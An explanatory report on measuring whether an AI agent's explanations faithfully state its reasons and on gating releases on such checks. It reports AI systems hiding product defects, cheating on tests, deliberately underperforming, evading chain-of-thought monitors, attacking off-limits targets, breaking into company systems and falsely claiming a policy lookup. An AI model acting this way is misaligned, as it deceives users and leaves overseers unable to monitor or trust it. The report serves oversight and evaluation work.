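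Suppose the refund agent reasons twice about a borderline refund for a kettle. It would approve with 90% probability after the first chain and 10% after the second. If it approves after the first chain, the reward is ln 0.90 − ln 0.50 ≈ 0.59, counting the decision as one word. If the probability of approval were 60% after either chain, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain the agent wrote would tell a reader nothing about the decision. A second term penalizes changes in which output follows from a given chain, so that the model can't easily develop a private code.

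One of their tests resembles the refund desk. They started with a customer-support model that had been trained, using other researchers' methods, to hide product defects and disguise its reasoning about them. Before the new training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied a defect in 24.5% of those conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

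In a second test, a programming model had learned to cheat on its tests without revealing it. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Rewarding longer reasoning produced chains of about the same length but a detection rate of only 3.9%, so extra length explains little of the gain. In both tests, outputs also depended more on the reasoning and agreed with it more often, but the dependence did not increase on three safety benchmarks. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown how well the gains survive further training, and they note that the method takes a lot of compute for agents that take many steps.

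Informative reasoning would not necessarily raise the refund agent's acknowledgement rate. An argument that a small scratch counts as damage predicts approval very well, even if the customer note led the agent to make it. The team would still need a hint test to find out whether it did.

None of these successes came from training with the test's result as the reward. A refund team with access to its model's weights can reasonably train for faithfulness, as long as it doesn't train on the score that decides the release.

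### Whether better scores lead to better decisions

A real gain in faithfulness helps the refund desk only if it leads staff to make better decisions. User studies usually compare giving people an explanation with giving them none, or one style of explanation with another. They seldom vary how faithful the explanations are.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and each condition had 25 people.

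| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against an answer worked best when the answer was wrong, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point difference.

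The ratings are more worrying for a team that hopes people will notice unfaithful explanations. Participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the AI had answered. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw only one explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine. Staff at the refund desk see one explanation at a time, so they probably wouldn't notice if the acknowledgement rate fell.

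Access to evidence may help more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not make people over-rely on the model, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Evidence would not help in the cracked kettle example, though, because only an explanation that mentioned the customer note would reveal the note's influence.

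The refund team can test whether such a mention changes what staff do. It collects 150 past requests that the agent approved against policy because of the note. Staff see an explanation that mentions the note's role for half of the requests and one that omits it for the rest. If staff stop 40% of the bad refunds without the mention and 60% with it, about 75 independent judgments in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The team should mix in justified refunds to check that staff don't start stopping those too. It should count decisions instead of asking staff how much they trust the agent because, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) points out, reported trust may differ from actual reliance. If the mention doesn't improve staff decisions, the team should improve how it presents explanations before it adopts a stricter threshold.

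### Protecting the gate

The refund team should keep two sets of test cases: a development set, which developers can read and run the agent on as often as they like, and a hidden set, which only the gate uses. A developer who knows that every test plants a note about a long-standing customer can add a line about such notes to the agent's prompt without seeing the hidden cases. The hidden set should therefore include kinds of cues that the development set lacks, as Hase and Potts did when they kept six cues out of training. At least one should weigh against a refund, such as a note that the customer returns many items.

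The team can then compare how much each score has changed since the last release. If the development score has risen by 15 points and the hidden score by one, the agent has mostly learned to handle the cues its developers knew about. Comparing the changes is more informative than comparing the scores themselves, because agents acknowledge some cues far more readily than others.

Hidden cases gradually leak because developers can usually read the agent's logs, and someone who has to fix a failed release will want to see the cases it failed. The gate should log its runs separately and report the kind of cue, the number of omissions, and a similar case from the development set. Each month, the team can move 50 hidden cases to the development set and replace them. At $3.60 per influenced case, that costs $180 a month and renews a set of 200 every four months. The team also has to run the current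 release on the new cases, or a harder set could look like a regression.

A second metric that nobody tunes for can reveal gains that exist only on the first. The refund team could occasionally audit how well explanations help a reader predict the agent's decisions on edited requests. If the acknowledgement rate climbs over several releases while the audit results stay flat, someone should read a sample of explanations. This pattern doesn't prove that anyone gamed the gate, since Sun and colleagues found that different metrics reward different properties. The second metric loses its value once developers choose versions by it. Mendi and Bent kept their tests of the model's internal activity out of the training reward for this reason.

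The team should also limit how often developers can query the gate. With three attempts per release instead of 20, the expected gain from luck falls from 5.3 points to 2.4. The gate should log every attempt, including those on versions that developers abandoned, so that a reviewer can see whether a version passed on its first try or its third. Once the attempts run out, the next version needs new cases.

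These rules are hard to enforce if the people who want the release also control the gate. Someone outside the development team should own the hidden cases, the judge's instructions and the thresholds, and should approve any change to them. On GitHub, the required check should apply to administrators too. In a small company, the owner could be someone on staff who approves large refunds, since a misleading explanation would fool them. The owner should also read every change to the agent's prompt and ask about any line that mentions a cue. To discourage needless blocks, the owner should publish how many blocked versions later turned out to be no worse than the release they would have replaced.

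## What frontier developers do with these measurements

The largest AI developers also test how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behavior, which they usually call monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI measured a substantial drop in the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and released the model anyway. The company already had tests that could stop staff from using the model widely, but those tests measured the model's behavior, not its monitorability.

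### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior. The monitor is usually another language model. The property is usually misconduct, such as cheating on a task, but it can be something harmless, such as using a hint.

Monitorability is how much an observer can detect, which differs from whether the agent's reasoning faithfully reports what caused a decision. If the customer note leads the refund agent to argue that a small scratch counts as damage, its reasoning omits the cause, but a monitor might notice the stretched argument and flag the refund anyway. Conversely, the agent could record its real reasons in a shorthand that the monitor can't follow. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, so a team can raise the score by using a better one without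 changing the agent.

Developers measure monitorability because they run such monitors themselves. OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. A model's reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model's actions look innocent. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look like an honest failure.

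### OpenAI's evaluation suite

OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in December 2025, with 24 test environments of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. This is a hint test scored from the monitor's side.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
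- Outcome-property evaluations measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, combines two rates into one score:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0 and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. This is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts use, with the monitor's verdicts in place of the model's acknowledgements.

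OpenAI's main finding was that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they saw the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Monitorability barely changed over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it.

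Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped the monitor. This helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. So asking the refund agent whether the note mattered would probably help staff less than it would help a monitor that can read the reasoning.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths.

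Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, and it left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed, except in two environments. In one of these, a set of health questions, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, as the refund agent's explanation did for the cracked kettle.

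Astra's final answers to the same health questions cited the intervention more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear gain in faithfulness. So one update can make the explanation users see more faithful while making the hidden reasoning less faithful, and developers therefore have to specify which text a gate scores.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide misconduct when told to. Astra evaded some monitors more often than Sol did. A sensitive monitor with access to everything Astra wrote and did caught nearly all of the attempted sabotage, but OpenAI concluded that this monitor probably could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the long reasoning that a hard task requires.

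The table compares the two models on tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
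| Human time needed for math problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in very hard security tasks (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |

In the first three rows, a higher number is a bad sign for monitoring. A model that can control its reasoning could use that control to mislead a monitor, and a model that needs no written reasoning leaves the monitor less to read. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that some of the math problems may have been in Astra's training data.

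OpenAI cited evidence like that in the last two rows to justify releasing the model, arguing that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions and that the worst monitoring results came from tests where it had told the model to hide. It also extended its misconduct monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement published with the release, lists the drop in monitorability among the seven most important facts about the launch.

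OpenAI identified misconduct in the simulated coding tasks by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behavior. The test with the off-limits target doesn't have this problem because it scores the model's actions. Outside testers' results were less reassuring. In UK AISI's simulated security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

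### A limit without a number

OpenAI promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit but said it would share more about its approach in the following months.

A release gate would require OpenAI to specify the score, the monitor, and how much reasoning the model may do. The same model could pass or fail depending on the reasoning setting, because Astra looks much worse at the medium setting than when its reasoning is as long as Sol's. OpenAI would also need a fixed reference point. If a limit on further decline is measured from Astra, it already accepts the drop from Sol to Astra, and resetting the limit for each new model would allow a slow decline that a fixed floor would prevent.

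OpenAI treated alignment more strictly. Earlier in 2026, its internal agents had broken into its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely as coding agents. It also restricted their use for an initial period and paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI's account of these steps does not give the passing scores, so outsiders can't judge how strict the requirement was.

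OpenAI says it treats failed alignment tests and drops in monitorability differently because it relies mainly on the model being aligned and sees monitoring as an extra layer of protection. A failed alignment test also gives the developer more to work with than a drop in monitorability, because it can point to a forbidden action that the developer can try to train away. When OpenAI released Astra, it was still investigating why the model had gained so much control over its reasoning, so blocking the release over monitorability could have delayed it indefinitely.

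Critics thought the drop still mattered. The day before the release, Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert* that better monitoring might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was about to make monitoring harder. Semafor quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning and called this "extremely concerning". Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not give up scrutiny to gain capability.

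OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, points out that the same essay presents this kind of monitoring as OpenAI's main bet. This is the critics' strongest point, because a company that depends on a safeguard has more reason to set a minimum for it.

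### Why monitorability is falling

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. More of either makes a model harder to monitor. Models could do more without written reasoning when their base model, the version before later training, had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

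OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. It was less pessimistic in December 2025, when reinforcement learning appeared to do little harm. Astra seems to have contributed to this change of view, because its control over its reasoning grew markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused this growth by directly grading the reasoning.

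These findings make a monitorability gate hard for a developer to adopt. A developer loses nothing by removing a bad line from a prompt, but it can't make its base model worse at predicting text without giving up some of the capability it wants to sell. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability and asked all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

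Outside measurements show the same trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, had a 50% success rate on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of questions that models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, Astra's jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about three years, although UK AISI tested only math and Redwood tested a wider range of tasks. Redwood's tests are cheap to run, so developers have little excuse for not tracking this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties UK AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

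### Anthropic, Google and the European Union

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, so no such score could have blocked that model's release. Cheng also points out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for some of its highest-priority goals, has no goal for alignment, so it sets no alignment target for a new model to meet.

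The training accident that Google describes in its card for Gemini 4 Argon did not involve a production model, so Google can use the figures from it to guide training but could not have used them to decide whether to release Argon. According to Cheng, the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet. A release gate therefore could not have caught this weakness.

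Asking developers to report monitorability is a weaker demand than blocking releases over it, and it has more support. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Pachocki and researchers from several leading developers, asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office, which oversees such models. The regulator would learn from a filing that monitorability had dropped, but a duty to report a drop does not limit its size. Companies that build on the model would not receive the filing, so the refund team still depends on what its provider chooses to publish.

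### What a company using a hosted model can learn

Suppose the refund agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and the team is considering a move to Astra. The system card doesn't show whether the agent's explanations will get better or worse. Most of its monitorability results concern reasoning that the team can't read, and the final answers improved in some tests. The drop is a good reason for the team to repeat its own validation and hint test before switching, but not to reject the model.

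The team also may not be able to monitor the agent as OpenAI does. When UK AISI used the interface available to ordinary customers, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated security tasks. OpenAI monitors outside use for misconduct such as deleting data without approval or disabling security controls, but this is unlikely to stop a refund whose stated reason left out a customer note.

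The methods are easier to reuse than the scores. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for the g-mean² score and most of the suite's datasets. The refund team can apply the same method to its own hint test without running the agent again. For each of the 800 test cases, it gives a monitor the request, the tool log and the reason field, and asks whether the note changed the decision. This costs about $4 at half a cent per judgment. The result shows how well a careful reader could detect the note's influence from the information staff have.

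OpenAI considers an intervention evaluation unreliable, and does not report it, if the intervention had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases. This rule is also worth copying. The refund team's test would qualify if the note changed one decision in four, but not if it changed one in fifty. The team should also run both models at a fixed reasoning setting and record how long their reasoning is, if the provider reports it. Otherwise, it could mistake a model that reasons less for one that has become worse at reporting its reasons.

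## Deciding whether a failed check should block, warn or only report

A team should decide what a failed check will do before it sees a result. When OpenAI measured Astra's drop in monitorability, it had set no limit, so none of its rules determined whether the drop was too large. For each of its checks, the refund team can choose one of four responses to a failure:

- **Block:** the version can't ship until it passes.
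- **Block with a signed override:** the version can't ship unless a named person accepts the failure in writing.
- **Warn:** developers see the failure but can ship anyway.
- **Track only:** the score goes on a chart, and nobody has to respond.

### The case for blocking

A warning is easy to ignore under deadline because the person reading it often wants to ship. AWS argues that standardized tests hold every change to the same standard, however urgent. The evidence that developers ignore failures comes from ordinary software. In the Firefox study, for example, crash reports rose after developers ignored flaky tests. There seems to be no comparable study of explanation checks. The Firefox developers also had some reason to distrust their tests, so the study supports making checks reliable at least as much as making them block releases.

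A better argument for blocking is that a release can't go out just because nobody responded, as it can after a warning. Someone has to decide to ship it and sign that decision. In the bank project that De Jesus describes, a prompt that fails the gate can't ship until a reviewer looks at it. The pipeline stores the runs, scores and prompt version behind each verdict, so a reviewer can check the exact wording months later. Producing this by hand took weeks, and the team had often changed the system by the time the evidence was ready.

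### Laws that require accurate reasons

The law requires accurate reasons for some decisions. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B gives people a right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can cite only factors in that system, and it can't leave out a principal reason for the refusal. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without further detail.

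A lender can't just choose the nearest standard phrase. Under the notes on the rule's sample forms, which CustomsMobile republishes, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

This duty has survived recent deregulation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI that they couldn't rely on the sample checklist when it didn't give the real reasons. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau withdrew that circular, an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other guidance documents, and cut back its enforcement. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, which still applies. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns the statement of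 reasons. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the bureau issued a new circular on AI in May 2026. That report is unconfirmed, but the duty applies whether or not it is correct.

Bank supervisors have not prescribed a test for such reasons. De Jesus notes that the revised federal guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, though banks are still expected to apply appropriate controls. The advocacy group Better Markets has criticized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for neglecting the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

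From January 1, 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A bank could take much of the required data from its tool logs. But a list of data does not show which item decided the case, so an applicant could see a note in the list without learning that it caused the refusal.

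Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that deploy AI, says the deployer must provide the explanation even when a person makes the final decision.

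It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The current text of Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the act's timetable, lists the act as applying since August 2, 2026, with exceptions that do not include Article 86. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed other parts of the act, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now start on December 2, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until then.

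Neither law is likely to cover an ordinary refund. If the shop also let the agent decide who may pay in installments, Regulation B would probably apply in the United States. A release gate alone would not satisfy it, because the rule applies to every refusal and the gate measures a rate.

A lender can avoid much of this problem by taking the reasons from a scoring system instead of the agent's own explanation. One method in the CFPB's commentary finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified. Code can then block any notice whose reasons don't match those factors. But if the applicant passes the scoring stage and the lender refuses after a further assessment, the reasons must come from that assessment. If an agent made that assessment, the lender again depends on the agent's explanation being faithful.

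### The case against blocking

The most serious objection to blocking a release is that the check may not measure faithfulness. Most published metrics did badly in validation, and a gate built on one of them could hold back good versions and let worse ones through. This objection doesn't apply equally to every check. When code compares an agent's claims with its tool log, the right answer is known. A hint test can be used to block releases if it passes validation on the team's own agent.

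False blocks also make reviewers more likely to override the gate. In the earlier threshold example, the gate blocked about 20 of every 100 versions, and only 7 of those had got worse. If reviewers came to expect false alarms and approved nine in ten blocked versions without reading the results, the gate would stop fewer than one of the ten regressions, and the team would still have to run every test. Requiring reviewers to sign their approvals helps only if someone later checks whether those approvals were right.

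A blocking threshold also encourages developers to tune the agent to the check, especially when a release is stuck just below the threshold. They may do the same with a warning if their manager watches the score. Hidden test cases and a limit on attempts reduce this in both cases. The log check is harder to exploit. If the team also checks for skipped steps, the straightforward way to pass is for the agent to make true claims.

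Finally, blocking a release keeps the current version in service, and that version has its own faults. Suppose a release fixes a bug that pays some customers twice, but the release also lowers the acknowledgement rate. Blocking it could do more harm than the misleading explanations would. The team can usually ship the bug fix separately, which is easier when releases are small. It can't split a model change this way, so it needs a way to override the block.

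Together, these arguments favor blocking on a few well-tested checks and reporting the rest.

### Five questions for each check

The team asks these questions in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Response to a failure if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Has the check told true explanations from false ones on the current model? | Track only |
| Does an unchanged release pass it nearly every time? | Track only |
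| Does anyone act on the explanation? | Warn |
| Would a misleading explanation do enough harm to justify the false blocks? | Warn |
| Is every failure a definite fault that the team can fix? | Block with a signed override |

If all five answers are yes, the check blocks with no override.

The order matters because a bad check is no more useful when the stakes are high. If a misleading explanation could do great harm and the only available check has failed validation, the team should have people read the explanations.

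For the refund agent, staff act on the reasons for large refunds, and customers use the reasons for refusals to decide whether to complain. Assume that the team has tested its hint-test judge on 400 true explanations and that the false-alarm rate stayed at 7%, so the judge now meets the team's standard. The procedure then gives these results:

| Check | Deciding answer | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
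| Claims against the tool log | Every false claim is a fault, and developers can fix it | Block |
| Overall acknowledgement rate | A failure may be due to chance or to a model the team can't change | Block with a signed override |
| Acknowledgement rate for large refunds | The same, but the harm is greater | Block with a signed override from the refunds desk |
| Acknowledgement rate for each cue | Too few cases for a stable result | Track only |
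| Occasional audit with CHIVE | Results vary with the experiments the investigator chooses | Track only |

None of these checks ends up as a warning. A check on the agent's internal notes might be one if it were valid and stable but nobody used the notes to make decisions.

### One release, from commit to rollout

Version 4.11 of the refund agent is in service. Customers complain that its explanations are too long, so a developer creates version 4.12 by adding a line to the prompt: "Give the reason in at most 30 words and name the policy section."

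When the developer commits the change, the pipeline runs 50 test requests, and code compares each explanation with the tool log. In three runs, the agent writes that it checked section 4 of the policy, but the log contains no policy lookup. The new line required a section number, and the agent supplied one without looking it up. The check blocks the change, and nobody can override it. The developer changes the code so that the agent can't decide until it has opened the policy, and all 50 runs then pass.

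That night, the team runs the hint test, a sequential test that separates an acknowledgement rate of 80% from one of 70%. After 200 cases in which the cue influenced the agent, the limit for one test, the agent has acknowledged the cue in 150. The running total is 0.24, between the pass boundary of −1.56 and the fail boundary of 2.77, so the result is inconclusive. The reviewer authorizes up to 200 more cases with the same boundaries. The agent acknowledges the cue in 32 of the next 38, which brings the total to −1.60, and the version passes. The extra cases cost about $137.

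The team tests large refunds separately, on 100 influenced cases for each version. Version 4.12 acknowledges the cue in 78 cases, and version 4.11, run on the same day, does so in 90. The team blocks any version that scores at least eight points below the current one, so 4.12 fails. An unchanged agent would fail this check about 4% of the time. The failure goes to H. Brandt, who leads the staff who approve large refunds.

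**Triage.** Brandt first needs to know whether the agent has become worse. The team checks the least expensive explanations first.

| What the team finds | Likely cause | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs ended early, or the customer note was missing | Broken test | Discards the run, repairs the test and repeats it |
| Version 4.11 has also fallen below its usual score | Change in the provider, the judge or the test environment | Suspends the verdict and investigates |
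| The judge gives new verdicts on stored explanations | Changed judge | Restores the old judge, or validates the new one and rescores both versions |
| Human readers find no drop between the versions | Judge that misreads the new style | Overturns the block and revalidates the judge |
| Human readers find the drop too | Worse agent | Upholds the block |

In this case, every run finished and every note loaded. Version 4.11's score has barely changed from 91 the week before. The judge repeats 198 of its 200 verdicts on stored explanations. It could still have trouble with shorter explanations, so two members of the refunds desk read all 200 explanations from the large-refund test without knowing which version wrote each one or whether the refund was justified. Chaduvula and colleagues similarly hide the outcome of a task from the language model that judges their agents' runs, so that success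 or failure can't influence its verdict. At half a minute per explanation, the reading takes each person less than two hours. The two readers find 91 acknowledgements from version 4.11 and 80 from version 4.12, so the agent really is worse.

The omissions occur mostly in refunds that need several reasons. With only 30 words, the agent names the damage and the policy section but leaves out the customer note.

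**The decision.** The shop wants shorter explanations before a weekend sale, and the overall test passed. Brandt approves version 4.12 for small refunds and keeps large ones on version 4.11. The log entry reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.12, compared with 4.11 |
| Change | Reasons limited to 30 words; policy section required |
| Failed check | Acknowledgement rate for large refunds |
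| Result | 78 of 100, against 90 of 100 for 4.11 on the same day; a drop of 8 or more blocks |
| Test | Hidden case set 14, first attempt; judge and instructions unchanged |
| Triage | Readers found 80 and 91 acknowledgements; the agent is worse |
| Cause | Word limit |
| Decision | Override for small refunds only; large refunds stay on 4.11 |
| Reason | Overall test passed; staff do not use these explanations to approve small refunds |
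| Signed by | H. Brandt, refunds desk |
| Expires | After 14 days; small refunds then return to 4.11 unless a new version has passed |

The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent. The entry also records what the reviewer knew, so someone can later judge whether the override was reasonable. A week later, version 4.13 raises the limit to 60 words and acknowledges the cue in 89 of 100 large refunds. It replaces both versions.

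### Rollout and live traffic

Real requests may differ from the test cases, so the team starts by shadow testing a version that passes for a day, with the payment tool disconnected. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and 400 of them have a customer note on file. The team runs those 400 with and without the note. If the note changes one decision in four, the team gets 100 cases where the note influenced the decision, for $360.

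The team then gives the new version 5% of real requests, followed by 25% and finally all of them. At 5%, only about five influenced cases arrive each day, so collecting 100 would take almost three weeks. The shadow test is therefore much better than the early stages at detecting a change in the acknowledgement rate. After the rollout, the team can repeat the shadow test one day each month to look for provider updates.

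The log check can run on every live decision because it needs no extra runs of the agent. If an explanation includes a policy lookup that isn't in the log, the pipeline can hold that refund and send it to staff without stopping the release. If more than three of the first 1,000 live explanations contain a false claim, the team returns to the old version. This rule would be triggered about 2% of the time by an agent that makes one false claim per 1,000 explanations, and about 73% of the time by one that makes five.

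Problems in live traffic should also lead to new tests. In De Jesus's example, a monitor flags a draft that calls a fund "a safe bet" and queues it for review. A reviewer records what the draft should have said, and the case can then join the test set with that correction, never the suspect output, as the right answer. The refund desk can do the same when staff find an explanation that left out the note. Adding failures makes the test set harder, so De Jesus compares scores only between runs on the same version.

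### When to promote or retire a check

A new check should start in track-only mode. For its first 30 releases, the team records which versions it would have blocked and has people read explanations from those versions. Suppose it would have blocked nine, and four of them were worse. If a false pass does three times as much harm as a false block, blocking is worthwhile when at least 25% of blocks are right. Four out of nine is 44%, but with so few blocks the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. The team might let the check block releases unless someone signs an override, then decide whether to make the rule stricter after more releases. It should also read explanations from some versions that passed, because reading only blocked ones won't reveal what the check misses.

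The owner of the gate reviews the overrides every quarter. If most of the overridden versions were no worse than the ones they replaced, the check is too strict, and the team should make it a warning until they have improved and revalidated it. If many were worse, the approvals are the problem, and the team should require a second signature.

When the model changes, a hint test returns to track-only status until the team has revalidated it. AWS warns that test sets stop revealing regressions as an agent's abilities change. The team should retire a hint test when its cue changes fewer than 10% of decisions, the limit OpenAI uses for its own intervention tests, or when the agent no longer sees the cue. For example, if the shop stops giving the agent customer notes, it no longer needs a test of whether the agent admits their influence. The team should record the date and reason for the retirement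 in the same log as the overrides, so that nobody mistakes a missing score for a pass.
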